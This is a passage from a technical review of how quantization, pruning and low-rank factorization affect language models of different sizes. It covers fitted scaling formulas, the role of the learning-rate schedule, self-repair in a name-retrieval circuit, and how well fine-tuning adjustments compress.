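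An older version of the method always chose the weight that would do the least damage as the next one to round. Frantar and colleagues found that rounding weights in a fixed order works almost as well, especially in large layers. Using a fixed order makes the method fast enough for OPT-175B.

The table converts their WikiText-2 results for the OPT family into rises in loss, in nats.

| Parameters | Plain rounding, 4 bits | GPTQ, 4 bits | GPTQ, 3 bits |
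|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.30 | 0.118 | 0.67 |
| 350 million | 0.16 | 0.097 | 0.43 |
| 1.3 billion | 1.19 | 0.056 | 0.36 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.31 | 0.032 | 0.30 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.11 | 0.048 | 0.31 |
| 13 billion | 0.11 | 0.018 | 0.14 |
| 30 billion | 0.14 | 0.007 | 0.07 |
| 66 billion | 2.47 | 0.022 | 0.42 |
| 175 billion | 0.23 | 0.004 | 0.04 |

With GPTQ at 4 bits, the damage falls about thirtyfold from the smallest network to the largest. OPT-66B is an exception, possibly because many units in its early layers are dead. Plain rounding shows no such trend, and it damages OPT-175B twice as much as OPT-6.7B. As with pruning, the cruder method would lead to a different conclusion about the effect of size.

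Undertraining could explain this trend too, because these are the same OPT models. Separating the effects of size and undertraining requires experiments that vary both.

### Two formulas for the damage

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained models of four sizes, from 30 to 220 million parameters, on amounts of text from 1.5 to 26 billion tokens. Their longest runs reached almost 900 tokens per parameter. They rounded the finished networks with GPTQ and fitted the rise in loss δ with

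$$\delta=C\,\frac{D^{0.507}}{N^{0.344}}\,e^{-P/0.591}$$

where P is the number of bits per weight and C is a constant. Taking away one bit multiplies the damage by about 5.4. Ten times as much training text makes it 3.2 times as large. Ten times as many parameters, with the text held fixed, cuts it by 55%. Plain rounding and a third method, AWQ, gave the same pattern with somewhat different constants.

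When weights were rounded to low precision, further training could make the rounded network worse even as the original improved. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a network trained on more data packs more information into its weights, so the same amount of rounding does more harm. If they are right, tolerance to rounding is a rough gauge of how much information a network stores per weight.

A second study reached a similar formula from larger networks. In *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2024), the networks were six Pythia models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters, with 20 checkpoints of each, saved at up to 206 billion tokens. A fit to the training tokens alone had the damage growing as D to the power 0.53. The joint formula was

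$$\delta=0.017\,\frac{D^{0.525}}{N^{0.226}\,P^{5.50}}$$

Both formulas have larger networks losing less when the amount of text is fixed. But compute-optimal training increases the text along with the network. Substituting D = 20N leaves only the difference between the exponents of D and N:

- Kumar and colleagues' formula gives damage proportional to N^0.16, a rise of 46% for every tenfold increase in size.
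- Ouyang and colleagues' formula gives N^0.30, so the damage doubles.

According to these exponents, larger networks trained at a constant 20 tokens per parameter become somewhat less tolerant of rounding. Ouyang and colleagues list how many training tokens each size needs before 4-bit rounding raises the loss by 0.2 nats. Dividing their figures by the number of parameters gives about 1,440 tokens per parameter for a network of 1 billion parameters, 640 for 7 billion, 250 for 70 billion and 120 for 405 billion.

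The growth in damage is less certain than the absence of a gain, because it depends on a small difference between two fitted exponents. Kumar and colleagues consider their exponents similar enough to treat the damage as a power of D/N, which would stay constant when N and D grow in proportion. They also warn that their constants depend on the architecture and data. Either way, the formulas strengthen the case that the OPT trend reflects undertraining.

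### Does the learning rate explain the effect of data?

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, argue that both formulas fail to separate the effect of the amount of data from that of the learning rate. The learning rate sets how far the training algorithm moves the weights at each step. Developers lower it toward the end of training so the weights settle. A cosine schedule lowers it gradually over the whole run, whereas a warmup-stable-decay schedule holds it constant for most of the run and then lowers it quickly.

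They quantized hundreds of checkpoints from public training runs, including models of up to 32 billion parameters and runs of up to 15 trillion tokens (no single model had both). The clearest example is SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters and was trained on 11 trillion tokens. Its quantization error rose early in training, then stayed almost level for trillions of tokens while the learning rate was constant. When the learning rate began to fall, the error jumped well above any earlier value.

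To separate the two causes, they trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate for up to 100 billion tokens, and branched off shorter runs in which they lowered the rate at different points. After the rate was lowered, the models had similar quantization errors whether they had trained on about 10 billion tokens or 100 billion. Under Kumar and colleagues' formula, the damage would more than triple over that range, which is roughly 60 to 600 tokens per parameter.

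Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues then reran Kumar and colleagues' experiment at two model sizes. With the original cosine schedule, the damage grew with the amount of training data, as before. With the other schedule, it grew more slowly at 70 million parameters and not at all at 160 million. They also caution against comparing checkpoints from the middle of a run, which Ouyang and colleagues did, because the learning rate has not finished decaying at those points.

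A defender of the original claim could reply that the loss also drops sharply during the decay, so the network may be learning fine detail then that low-precision weights can't represent. Some evidence from 4-bit training fits this. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) reports that the gap in loss between 4-bit and 16-bit training widens as the learning rate falls. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that switching to higher precision for the decay phase narrows the gap.

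But this reply can't explain why two networks with nearly the same loss differ in how well they tolerate rounding. When Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues compared peak learning rates of 0.001 and 0.003, the full-precision models predicted text about equally well, but rounding did less damage to the model trained at the higher rate. Averaging the weights of several checkpoints also reduced the damage. Two networks that have learned about the same amount can therefore need different numbers of bits because of how training reached their final weights.

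Their measurements of curvature suggest that this happens because the loss rises more steeply around the current weights as the learning rate decays, so a small shift in the weights increases the loss more. In the 1990s, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber connected flatness to description length, arguing that weights in a flat region take fewer bits to specify. The local learning coefficient makes this idea precise in Bayesian terms.

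Training can also make a network more tolerant of rounding. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) rounded Qwen3-32B and an untrained network of the same design to NVFP4. Rounding changed the weights by almost the same relative amount in both, but by the last layer the error in the activations was 5.5 times as large in the untrained network. In the trained network, the error each layer adds tends to oppose the error it receives from earlier layers. This cancels about half of the newly added squared error over the first 48 of its 64 layers. Removing this cancellation from the middle layers almost tripled the final relative error.

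(The comparison concerns activations because an untrained network's predictions are already useless, so its loss is a poor guide to the damage.)

So the evidence supports only a fairly modest version of the claim that more knowledge makes weights harder to round. More training text increased the damage from rounding in the 70-million-parameter models under both schedules, and a network with very little data for its size probably has more precision than it needs. But an exponent of about 0.5 on the data isn't a measure of knowledge, because much of it comes from the learning-rate schedule.

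### Training with rounding in the loop

Rounding a finished network tests weights that were not trained for rounding. In quantization-aware training, the network makes every prediction with rounded weights, while the training algorithm updates a more precise copy of them. Training can therefore find weights that work well when rounded.

Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments of this kind. They found that a network with N weights of P bits performs like a full-precision network with

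$$N_{\mathrm{eff}}=N\,(1-e^{-P/2.67})$$

weights, ignoring a small offset in their fit. At 4 bits the factor is 0.78. Matching a full-precision network then takes about 29% more weights, but the whole description comes to only 5.2 bits per original weight instead of 16. At 3 bits it comes to 4.4.

Within this range, a network with more weights, each stored in fewer bits, can reach the same loss with a shorter total description. This favors the prediction only in the limited way that sparse training did, because this factor doesn't depend on N either.

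Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training*, tested whether a constant factor is right. They ran 268 experiments with models of 74 to 595 million parameters and 10 to 100 billion tokens, and checked the resulting formula on models of 973 million. When they rounded only the weights, to 4 bits, the gap in loss relative to 16-bit training was

$$\delta=0.252\,\frac{D^{0.161}\,(\log_2 G)^{0.353}}{N^{0.359}}$$

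where G is the number of weights that share a scale. More training data still makes the gap larger, contrary to the constant factor, but the exponent is about a third of Kumar and colleagues' value for rounding after training. The effect of data is also harder to blame on the learning rate here. In a test that rounded both weights and activations, the gap stayed nearly constant over an eightfold range of learning rates.

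Under this formula, the gap shrinks as networks grow, even with compute-optimal training. Setting D = 20N makes the gap proportional to N^−0.20, so it falls by 37% for every tenfold increase in size. For a 1-billion-parameter network with groups of 32 weights, the gap is only about 0.012 nats.

So the direction of the trend depends on whether the weights are rounded during or after training. Larger networks don't seem to end ordinary training with weights that tolerate rounding better, but they may be better at finding such weights when trained with rounding. The second result is arguably closer to the prediction, which concerns the shortest description a network of that size could have. But it could also be because a larger network has more ways to make up for a rounded weight, whatever it has learned.

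### The lowest precision that holds up in 2026

Four bits is now a common choice for most of a large model's weights. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter model whose developers used NVFP4, a 4-bit format, during pretraining on 20 trillion tokens. The model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, so each token passes through only 55 billion of the parameters. To estimate how much the lower precision raised the loss, the developers branched off short stretches of 16-bit training at three points. The 4-bit loss was less than 0.4% higher on average.

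The company's smaller models had larger gaps. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports a gap of just under 1% for a model that uses 3 billion parameters per token and under 0.6% for one that uses 8 billion. The formula for quantization-aware training predicts this trend. But the comparison is loose, because the Ultra figure comes from short branches rather than a full 16-bit run, and Ultra had only about 36 training tokens per parameter.

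Not all of these weights have 4 bits. The last 16 of Nemotron 3 Ultra's 108 layers, the attention projections, the embeddings and several other parts stayed at higher precision. According to *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), other developers made similar exceptions:

- OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has its expert weights in MXFP4, but not its attention, router, embeddings or output layer.
- Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking has 4-bit routed experts, which its developers obtained through quantization-aware training.
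- DeepSeek's 4-bit release has routed experts in 4 bits and most other parameters in 8.

Small models have ended up at the same precision. *MobileMoE* (2026) describes models for phones and similar devices whose training ends with a quantization-aware stage at 4 bits. But 4-bit precision seems to hurt very small models more. In experiments on models with 3 to 100 million parameters, *Mapping the Schedule x Bit-Width Boundary in Sub-100M Quantisation-Aware Training* (2026) found that 4-bit weights increased the loss about ten times as much as 6-bit weights did, and that this increase was smaller in larger models.

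Performance losses become more noticeable below 4 bits. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) reports average benchmark scores for Mixtral 8x7B of 72.7 at full precision, 70.9 with 3-bit experts and 58.7 with 2-bit experts. Giving more bits to the more sensitive experts, while keeping the average at 2 bits, raises the 2-bit score to 62.6.

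*Attend to Your Own Thoughts* (2026) goes further and restricts each weight to three values, which takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits. Across models of 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, smaller models were more sensitive to this restriction. Mixture-of-experts models were also more sensitive than dense models of comparable size, so a comparison across sizes can mislead if the large models are mixtures and the small ones are dense.

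The shared standard of 4 bits is weak evidence that large and small networks need the same precision, because chips handle certain formats quickly and a developer gains little speed from finding that a particular network needs only 3.4 bits. Still, these releases show no sign that the necessary precision falls steeply with size.

### Bits per parameter and total bits

The formulas for rounding after training also show how many bits per weight a larger network needs for rounding to harm it no more than a smaller one. The table compares a network that gets 4 bits per weight with one that has ten times as many weights. Its last row uses the invented example from the first section, in which the larger network reached the same loss on about 30% of the text.

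| Training text for the larger network | Bits per weight (Kumar) | Total bits (Kumar) | Bits per weight (Ouyang) | Total bits (Ouyang) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount | 3.5 | 8.8 times | 3.6 | 9.1 times |
| Ten times as much, for a constant ratio | 4.2 | 10.6 times | 4.5 | 11.3 times |
| 30% as much, for the same loss | 3.2 | 7.9 times | 3.2 | 8.1 times |

Bits per parameter can fall slightly as networks grow, but they rise if the ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant. The dispute over the learning rate affects this conclusion. If the amount of data has little effect once the learning-rate schedule is controlled, the first row is the best guide to all three cases, and a tenfold larger network saves about half a bit per weight. Quantization-aware training may allow a larger saving, but Chen, Zhang and colleagues fitted their formula only at 4 bits, so it can't be converted into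 a number of bits.

Total bits rise in every case, by a factor of about 8 to 11. A network with ten times as many weights would have to use only 0.4 bits per weight to match the smaller network's total at 4 bits per weight, and both formulas give far more than that. Total bits rise even in the last row, where the two networks have the same loss and the prediction should be most likely to hold.

The OPT measurements support a similar conclusion without any fitted formula. In Frantar and colleagues' GPTQ results, OPT-175B at about 2.2 bits per weight has a WikiText-2 perplexity of 9.58, and OPT-30B at 4 bits has almost the same perplexity, 9.63. At these precisions, the larger network takes up about 48 gigabytes and the smaller one about 15.

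All of these figures are upper bounds. Rounding gives every weight nearly the same number of bits, so it is a poor code for a network that uses its weights unevenly. A larger network whose training stopped early may still have weights close to their random starting values, so it could have a much shorter description than its rounded file.

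## Damage that benchmark scores conceal

Compression that barely changes a network's loss can still do harm, because the loss is an average over all tokens and rare errors have little effect on it. Suppose a certain fact is needed to predict one token in every million, and compression cuts the probability of the correct token from 50% to 0.3%. The loss on that token rises by about 5 nats, but the average loss rises by only 0.000005 nats. The 4-bit version of OPT-175B, whose average loss rose by 0.004 nats, could have lost 800 such facts.

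Damage inside a network can also leave its scores unchanged. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) cites Evan Duan's finding that rounding Gemma 2 2B to 7 bits degraded 18.7% of its active internal features even though its perplexity improved. The paper measures how much of such damage the rest of the network makes up for, and whether that amount changes with network size.

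### Retrieving Mary's name

In this test, a network continues sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", and the plausible wrong answer is "John". The network gives every possible next token a score called a logit, and a token whose logit is x higher than another's is e^x times as probable. Gupta and colleagues used six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Each intact model gives the right name a logit about 4 to 5 higher than the wrong name's on average, and chooses the right name at least 99% of the time.

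A limited set of attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, performs much of this computation. Retrieval heads find the right name and raise its logit, which copy-suppression heads then partly lower.

Removing the attention heads that contribute most to a task can do little harm. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the three main name-writing heads from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The correct name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their combined contribution, an effect called self-repair. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in this task to two heads that normally suppress the name and do so less after the removal. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair on ordinary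 text in several model families and sizes, though it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token.

Gupta and colleagues turn this into an exact account. If damage removes a direct contribution D from the right name's lead, the harm H that reaches the output is

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

where R is the amount regained through weaker suppression and B is the net change in the contributions of all other components. N is the effect of the final normalization, a step that rescales the network's internal signal before it computes the logits.

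Researchers switched off retrieval heads in both models and compared them when D, the damage before repair, was 0.5 logits. In the 410-million-parameter model, the three repair terms added up to about 0.55 logits, so the correct name's lead ended slightly larger than before. In the 12-billion-parameter model, about 0.38 logits of the damage remained. A benchmark would probably miss both results. Even in the larger model, where the lead fell from about 4.3 logits to 3.9, "Mary" was still about 50 times as probable as "John".

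A second experiment used new prompts and somewhat heavier damage. The table gives the results in logits. Its last column shows the harm when the experimenters held the main backup heads at their original outputs, so those heads could not respond to the damage.

| Parameters | Removed (D) | Regained from weaker suppression | Regained from other heads | Harm (H) | Harm with backup heads held fixed |
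|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.23 | −0.13 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | −0.03 | 0.35 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.32 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.88 |

The change with model size looks abrupt rather than gradual. The three smaller models repair all the damage, while the three larger ones pass on between 54% and 68% of it. Among the smaller models, the 410-million-parameter model repairs the damage mostly through weaker suppression, and the next two in size rely on other heads.

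### The same test with rounding and pruning

Switching heads off is cruder than compressing them, so Gupta and colleagues repeated the measurement with the retrieval heads' weights rounded to 4 bits. The share of the damage that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest Pythia model to 91% in the largest, with some variation in between. In the OPT models, it rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion.

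A separate sweep on Pythia-410M, which isn't part of the comparison across sizes, used a deliberately poor rounding grid. Rounding ten heads removed 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the correct name's lead fell by only 0.54 logits. This shows that self-repair also happens when the damaged heads are still running. The result doesn't show how a good quantizer would perform.

The pruning results are weaker. Gupta and colleagues switched off half of all attention heads but always kept the copy-suppression heads on. When they searched up to 200,000 random selections of heads for ones that included the most important retrieval heads, repair shrank as model size increased. With ordinary random selections, average repair stayed around zero and showed no clear trend.

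These results cover only one circuit and one kind of templated sentence. The interventions always left the copy-suppression heads intact, which real compression would not do. There is only one trained model of each size, so the error bars cover variation between prompts but not between training runs.

Training also complicates this result, as it did for OPT. Every Pythia model was trained on the same text, about 300 billion tokens, or roughly 730 tokens per parameter for the smallest model tested and 25 for the largest. The larger models' weaker self-repair could therefore come from their lower ratio of tokens to parameters rather than their size.

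### More fragile, or more compact?

The obvious interpretation is that larger networks are more fragile, at least in this circuit, because the same internal damage harms them more. Another is that they have less duplicate machinery. Deleting one byte can ruin a zip file but rarely matters in a plain text file, because compression removes the redundancy needed for repair. If larger networks resemble the zip file, their weaker self-repair is a sign of a more compact description.

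Copy suppression gives the compact reading some support. It reduces the right name's lead by about 1.1 logits in the intact 410-million-parameter model, compared with 0.2 logits in the 12-billion-parameter model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models first push the right name too far ahead of the wrong one and then correct this, whereas larger models need less correction. When they read out the lead after each layer, it rose above its final value in the four smaller models but not in the two largest. However, this overshoot disappeared when they compared the right name with the average of all other tokens instead of the wrong name.

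The 12-billion-parameter model has more backup heads, however. It takes 34 heads to account for 90% of the positive response to damage, compared with 9 in the 410-million-parameter model and 1 in the 1-billion-parameter model. These heads still matter, since holding them fixed raises the harm from 0.58 to 0.88 logits. Gupta and colleagues suggest that other heads may respond in the opposite direction and cancel much of the benefit, but they have not tested this. The large model therefore seems to have duplicate machinery, even though the overall effect of that machinery is small.

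Self-repair is not always a sign of duplication either. Rushing and Nanda found that final normalization could make up for around 30% of a removed head's direct effect. Removing a head tends to shrink the internal signal, and normalization then scales up what remains, so this compensation does not require a spare component to take over.

The trend may also differ among very small networks. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports that removing attention heads hurt a 14-million-parameter model about 30 times as much as a 410-million-parameter one on a test of word meanings. The comparison did not equalize the amount of internal damage between the two models, so the smaller one may simply have lost more.

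On balance, the fragile reading fits the evidence better because it relies only on what the experiment measured. Supporting the compact reading would also require measuring how many bits it takes to describe the circuit in each model, which nobody has done.

### Why larger networks can still lose less on average

The harm from compression is the damage to a network's components multiplied by the share of that damage that reaches the output. Gupta and colleagues hold the damage roughly constant to study the share that gets through. In practice, compression may damage the components of larger networks less, which could explain why some families of large models tolerate pruning and rounding better on average despite weak self-repair.

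There is a hint of this in their own experiment, where rounding as many as 170 retrieval heads to 4 bits in Pythia-2.8B removed less than 0.5 logits of direct contribution. Both effects appear within the OPT family. In the name task, the 6.7-billion-parameter model passes on a much larger share of the damage than the 125-million-parameter one, but 4-bit GPTQ raises its average loss by less than half as much.

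A large network could therefore do well on average and still be vulnerable if compression happens to hit one of its important circuits.

### The order in which abilities fail

Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, asked which abilities go first. They damaged eight models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters in seven ways. Four were random, such as adding noise or deleting layers, and three were standard compression methods: Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ. They tested 16 tasks, each in four answer formats, and fitted the results with

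$$c = e^{-n\,h}$$

where c is the share of the original above-chance score that survives. The strength h depends on the damage and is the same for every task, while the fragility n belongs to the task and its format. If one ability has twice the fragility of another, it keeps 64% of its score when the other keeps 80%.

The tasks failed in nearly the same order whatever the damage. Within a model, the order under two different random damages had a median correlation of 0.90, and the order under compression matched the order under random damage at 0.875. Three things predicted how early an ability would fail:

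- **Margin.** This is the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the best wrong one in the intact model. Fragility rose roughly as the inverse square of the margin, so halving the margin made an ability about four times as fragile.
- **Rarity.** Among facts that the intact model knew, those with rarer answers disappeared first.
- **Format.** Choosing from a list survived longest. Under compression, writing the answer twice was about 6.5 times as fragile, so when multiple choice keeps 95% of its score, the formula predicts about 72% for the answer written twice.

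Damage can stay hidden because a network keeps giving the right answer as its margin shrinks, until the margin is gone. The name task has a wide margin, so losing 0.4 logits changes almost no answers, but the same loss would change the answer to a question with a margin of 0.3.

Model size made little difference to the order of the tasks. The order in Qwen2.5-32B correlated at 0.90 with that in the smaller Qwen2.5 models. There were two exceptions. Different models did not share an order under GPTQ (the median correlation was 0.095), and long tasks, such as writing code or reasoning in steps, changed position depending on the kind of damage.

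### Rare facts, long inputs and less common languages

The finding on rare facts seems to contradict *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 compression methods on three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. Relative to their original accuracy, those models kept more of their knowledge about obscure subjects than about famous ones. Wang and Bagci suggest that the difference comes from method. Wu and colleagues sorted questions by the popularity of the subject, but losses on capital cities depended on how common the answer was. Wu and colleagues also included questions that the intact model could not reliably answer, where a common word might be right by luck both before and after compression. This explanation is plausible, but Wang and Bagci did not test it on the other study's data. In their own data, all eight models, including the larger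 ones, lost rare answers first.

On long inputs, the damage from quantization depends more on model family than on size. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, asked models to find facts hidden in passages of up to 128,000 tokens. Accuracy hardly changed with 8-bit weights but fell with 4-bit weights, especially on longer passages. Under the 4-bit method BNB-nf4, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 percentage points on the multilingual version of this test, while Qwen2.5 72B gained 0.6. Changes in the coherence of short stories followed size more closely. Averaged over quantization methods, coherence fell by 6.8% in Qwen2.5 7B and 2% in the 32B model, and rose by 0.7% in the 72B model.

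Differences between languages show why some losses can grow with model size. *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (Marie and Fujita, 2025) scored translations with COMET, an automatic measure of quality. The table gives the change in score for translation from English after rounding to about 2 bits with a method called GGUF. COMET scores aren't comparable between languages, so the numbers are best read down each column.

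| Network | French | Bengali | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | −8.0 | −19.3 | +3.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | −1.6 | −16.2 | −4.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | −1.2 | −5.3 | −10.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.3 | −29.4 | −10.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.2 | −2.0 | −8.8 |

Losses in French and Bengali shrink as models get larger in both families. In Zulu, they grow with model size in Qwen3, probably because the smallest model could barely translate into Zulu to begin with (it scored 27, compared with 55 for the 32B model), so its score had little room to fall.

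The damage also depends on the quantization method. In Marie and Fujita's tests, BNB-nf4 did well at 8 billion parameters but was the worst of the four 4-bit methods at 70 billion. Llama was the only family they tested at 70 billion, and pruning also did unusual damage to the 70B Llama 3, so the cause may be something particular to that network rather than its size.

*UniComp* (2026) reports that compression hurts multilingual performance more than English knowledge, but finds no consistent extra loss in languages with little training text. *Towards Inclusive NLP* (2025), which covers Arabic, English and Indic languages, reports that rounding to 4 or 8 bits works well but that aggressive pruning harms larger models more than smaller ones.

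## Low-rank factorization and intrinsic dimension

Pruning and quantization save bits on individual weights, whereas factorization relies on reusable patterns across a whole weight matrix, so it is closer to the idea of systematicity.

### Rank and the singular value decomposition

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of its rows needed to build all the others by scaling and adding. A multiplication table has rank 1 because every row is a multiple of the first. A sender needs to transmit only the first row and one multiplier for each of the others.

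Trained weight matrices rarely have low rank exactly, but some come close. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces:

$$W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top},\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge 0$$

The vectors u_i and v_i have length 1, and the singular value σ_i is the size of the piece. By the Eckart-Young-Mirsky theorem, keeping only the r largest pieces gives the closest matrix of rank r.

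A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. A rank-512 factorization replaces it with the product of a 4,096 by 512 matrix and a 512 by 4,096 matrix, which together have 2 × 4,096 × 512 entries, or about 4.2 million, a quarter of the original. The receiver needs no mask. The saving disappears once the rank reaches 2,048.

Researchers call networks low-rank or low-dimensional for at least three different reasons:

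- the trained weight matrices are close to matrices of low rank;
- the changes that fine-tuning makes to the weights have low rank;
- the activations vary in only a few dimensions.

Low-rank weights would make a network shorter to describe. But a network could have low-rank weight changes and low-dimensional activations and still have weights that hardly compress.

### How far trained weights can be factorized

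In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) truncated one matrix at a time in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and could often remove well over 90% of a matrix's pieces, smallest first, without damage. In the later layers, truncation could even improve the model. Truncating a single layer raised accuracy on a set of factual questions from 13.3% to 24.1%, mostly on facts that were rare in the training data. When they ran the layer on its small pieces alone, the model gave either a wrong answer of the right kind or a common word such as "the". The small pieces had apparently been overriding a correct answer held in the large ones.

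But the small pieces held some useful information, since the same kind of truncation raised perplexity on GPT-J's training text from 4.8 to as much as 5.0, an increase in loss of about 0.04 nats per token.

Factorizing many matrices at once does much more harm. In *Characterizing the Accuracy-Efficiency Trade-off of Low-rank Decomposition in Language Models*, Moar, Tahmasebi and colleagues (2024) factorized every matrix in selected layers of Llama 2 7B. Making the model 9% smaller lowered its accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. Accuracy was nearly the same whether they kept 500 pieces of each matrix, 250 or only one. If the largest 500 pieces captured most of what a matrix does, keeping 500 should have given far better accuracy than keeping one. The result therefore seems closer to deleting the layers than to finding a compact form for them.

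Plain truncation keeps the weights close to their original values. SVD-LLM, the baseline for several later methods, instead preserves the layer's outputs, as SparseGPT does. If X again holds the layer's inputs and S is a square matrix with SSᵀ = XXᵀ, then

$$\lVert (W-\widehat W)X\rVert_F=\lVert (W-\widehat W)S\rVert_F$$

so the best low-rank replacement comes from truncating WS and then multiplying by the inverse of S. Directions in which the inputs barely vary now count for little.

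Even with this correction, factorization is a weaker compressor than quantization. *SVD-Surgeon* (2026) reports perplexities of 15.68 for the intact OPT-1.3B and 14.06 for the intact OPT-2.7B. In its results for SVD-LLM, the lightest compression raises OPT-2.7B's perplexity to 17.60, which is worse than the intact OPT-1.3B, and heavier compression raises it above 7,000. Adjusting the remaining singular values to compensate for the missing ones helps a great deal when compression is heavy (on OPT-6.7B, it lowers perplexity from 945 to 46) but little when compression is mild. At fixed loss, then, factorizing OPT-2.7B gives a longer description than using OPT-1.3B as it is.

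There is little evidence that larger models factorize better. *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search* (2026) reports perplexities for models that keep 80% of their parameters. Llama 3.1 70B has a perplexity of 7.94 when every matrix is cut by the same share, and 4.53 when a search chooses how much to cut from each. Llama 3 8B has 10.04 under another way of choosing the cuts. Relative to the intact Llama 3 models in the pruning experiments, loss rises by 1.02 nats for the 70B with equal cuts, 0.46 for the 70B with the search, and 0.49 for the 8B. This comparison is loose because it mixes methods and two versions of Llama, but it shows no clear advantage for the 70B. As with pruning, the method matters more than the size. *AA-SVD* (2026) reports that SVD-LLM breaks down on Llama 3 models of 1 and 8 billion parameters when they keep 60% of their parameters, while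 a newer method keeps them working.

Training also makes factorization harder. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, truncated Pythia models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters at several points in training. They recorded the smallest share of parameters that kept the rise in loss to 0.5. This share mostly grew, although it leveled off late in training for the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

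Their results don't allow a fair comparison between sizes. They didn't change the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. Those tables hold most of the parameters in the smallest models, so the share for those models could never fall far below 100%.

### What fine-tuning adds to a finished network

Fine-tuning means training a finished network further on a particular task. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original matrix W and learns a low-rank addition to it, W′ = W + AB, where A and B are thin matrices. The fine-tuned network then needs only A and B in addition to the original network.

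Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, used a different restriction to ask how few numbers such an adjustment needs. They wrote the D weights of a network as

$$\theta=\theta_0+Pz$$

where θ₀ holds the pretrained weights, P is a fixed random matrix and z is a list of d numbers. Training can change only z, so it can move the weights only within a random d-dimensional slice of the full space. Repeating this with different values of d gives the intrinsic dimension, the smallest d at which the network reaches 90% of its score under ordinary fine-tuning. (Their best version also spends one number per layer on adjusting the size of the change there.)

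The table gives their estimates for two tasks. In MRPC, a network learns from about 3,700 examples to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. QQP is a similar task for pairs of questions, with about 363,000 training examples.

| Pretrained network | Numbers needed for MRPC | Numbers needed for QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
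| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

For MRPC, RoBERTa-Large needs 207 numbers, which fit in less than a kilobyte. But the threshold is lenient. If full fine-tuning gives 85% accuracy on a yes-or-no task, the restricted version needs only 76.5%, and coin flips would get 50%.

Larger networks needed fewer numbers. Aghajanyan and colleagues could not afford to train one design at many sizes, so they compared published models from eight families with different training methods. The trend appeared despite those differences. It looks like strong support for the prediction that larger networks have shorter descriptions, but it concerns a different object. The 207 numbers are useless to a receiver who doesn't already have RoBERTa-Large. In terms of code length,

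$$L(\text{fine-tuned})\le L(\text{pretrained})+L(\text{adjustment}\mid\text{pretrained})$$

and the intrinsic dimension bears only on the last term. The term before it covers over 300 million weights. The adjustment may well be short because the pretrained network is long: a taxi driver needs fewer directions than a tourist because the driver has already memorized the map. Another of their experiments fits this explanation. They trained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks along the way. It fell steadily as pretraining went on, though the network's size never changed.

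More recent work has made the adjustments far smaller. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, point out that even rank-1 LoRA trains about 3 million numbers in Llama 3 8B. Their method lets many matrices share a few trainable numbers. With 13 of them, stored in 26 bytes, Qwen2.5-7B went from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. (They also quote another group's starting score of 88.2% for the same model, so the real gain may be much smaller.)

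They too found that larger models need fewer numbers. Averaged over six sets of math problems, 13 numbers gave the 7B model about two thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning, while 16 numbers gave the 3B model less than a third.

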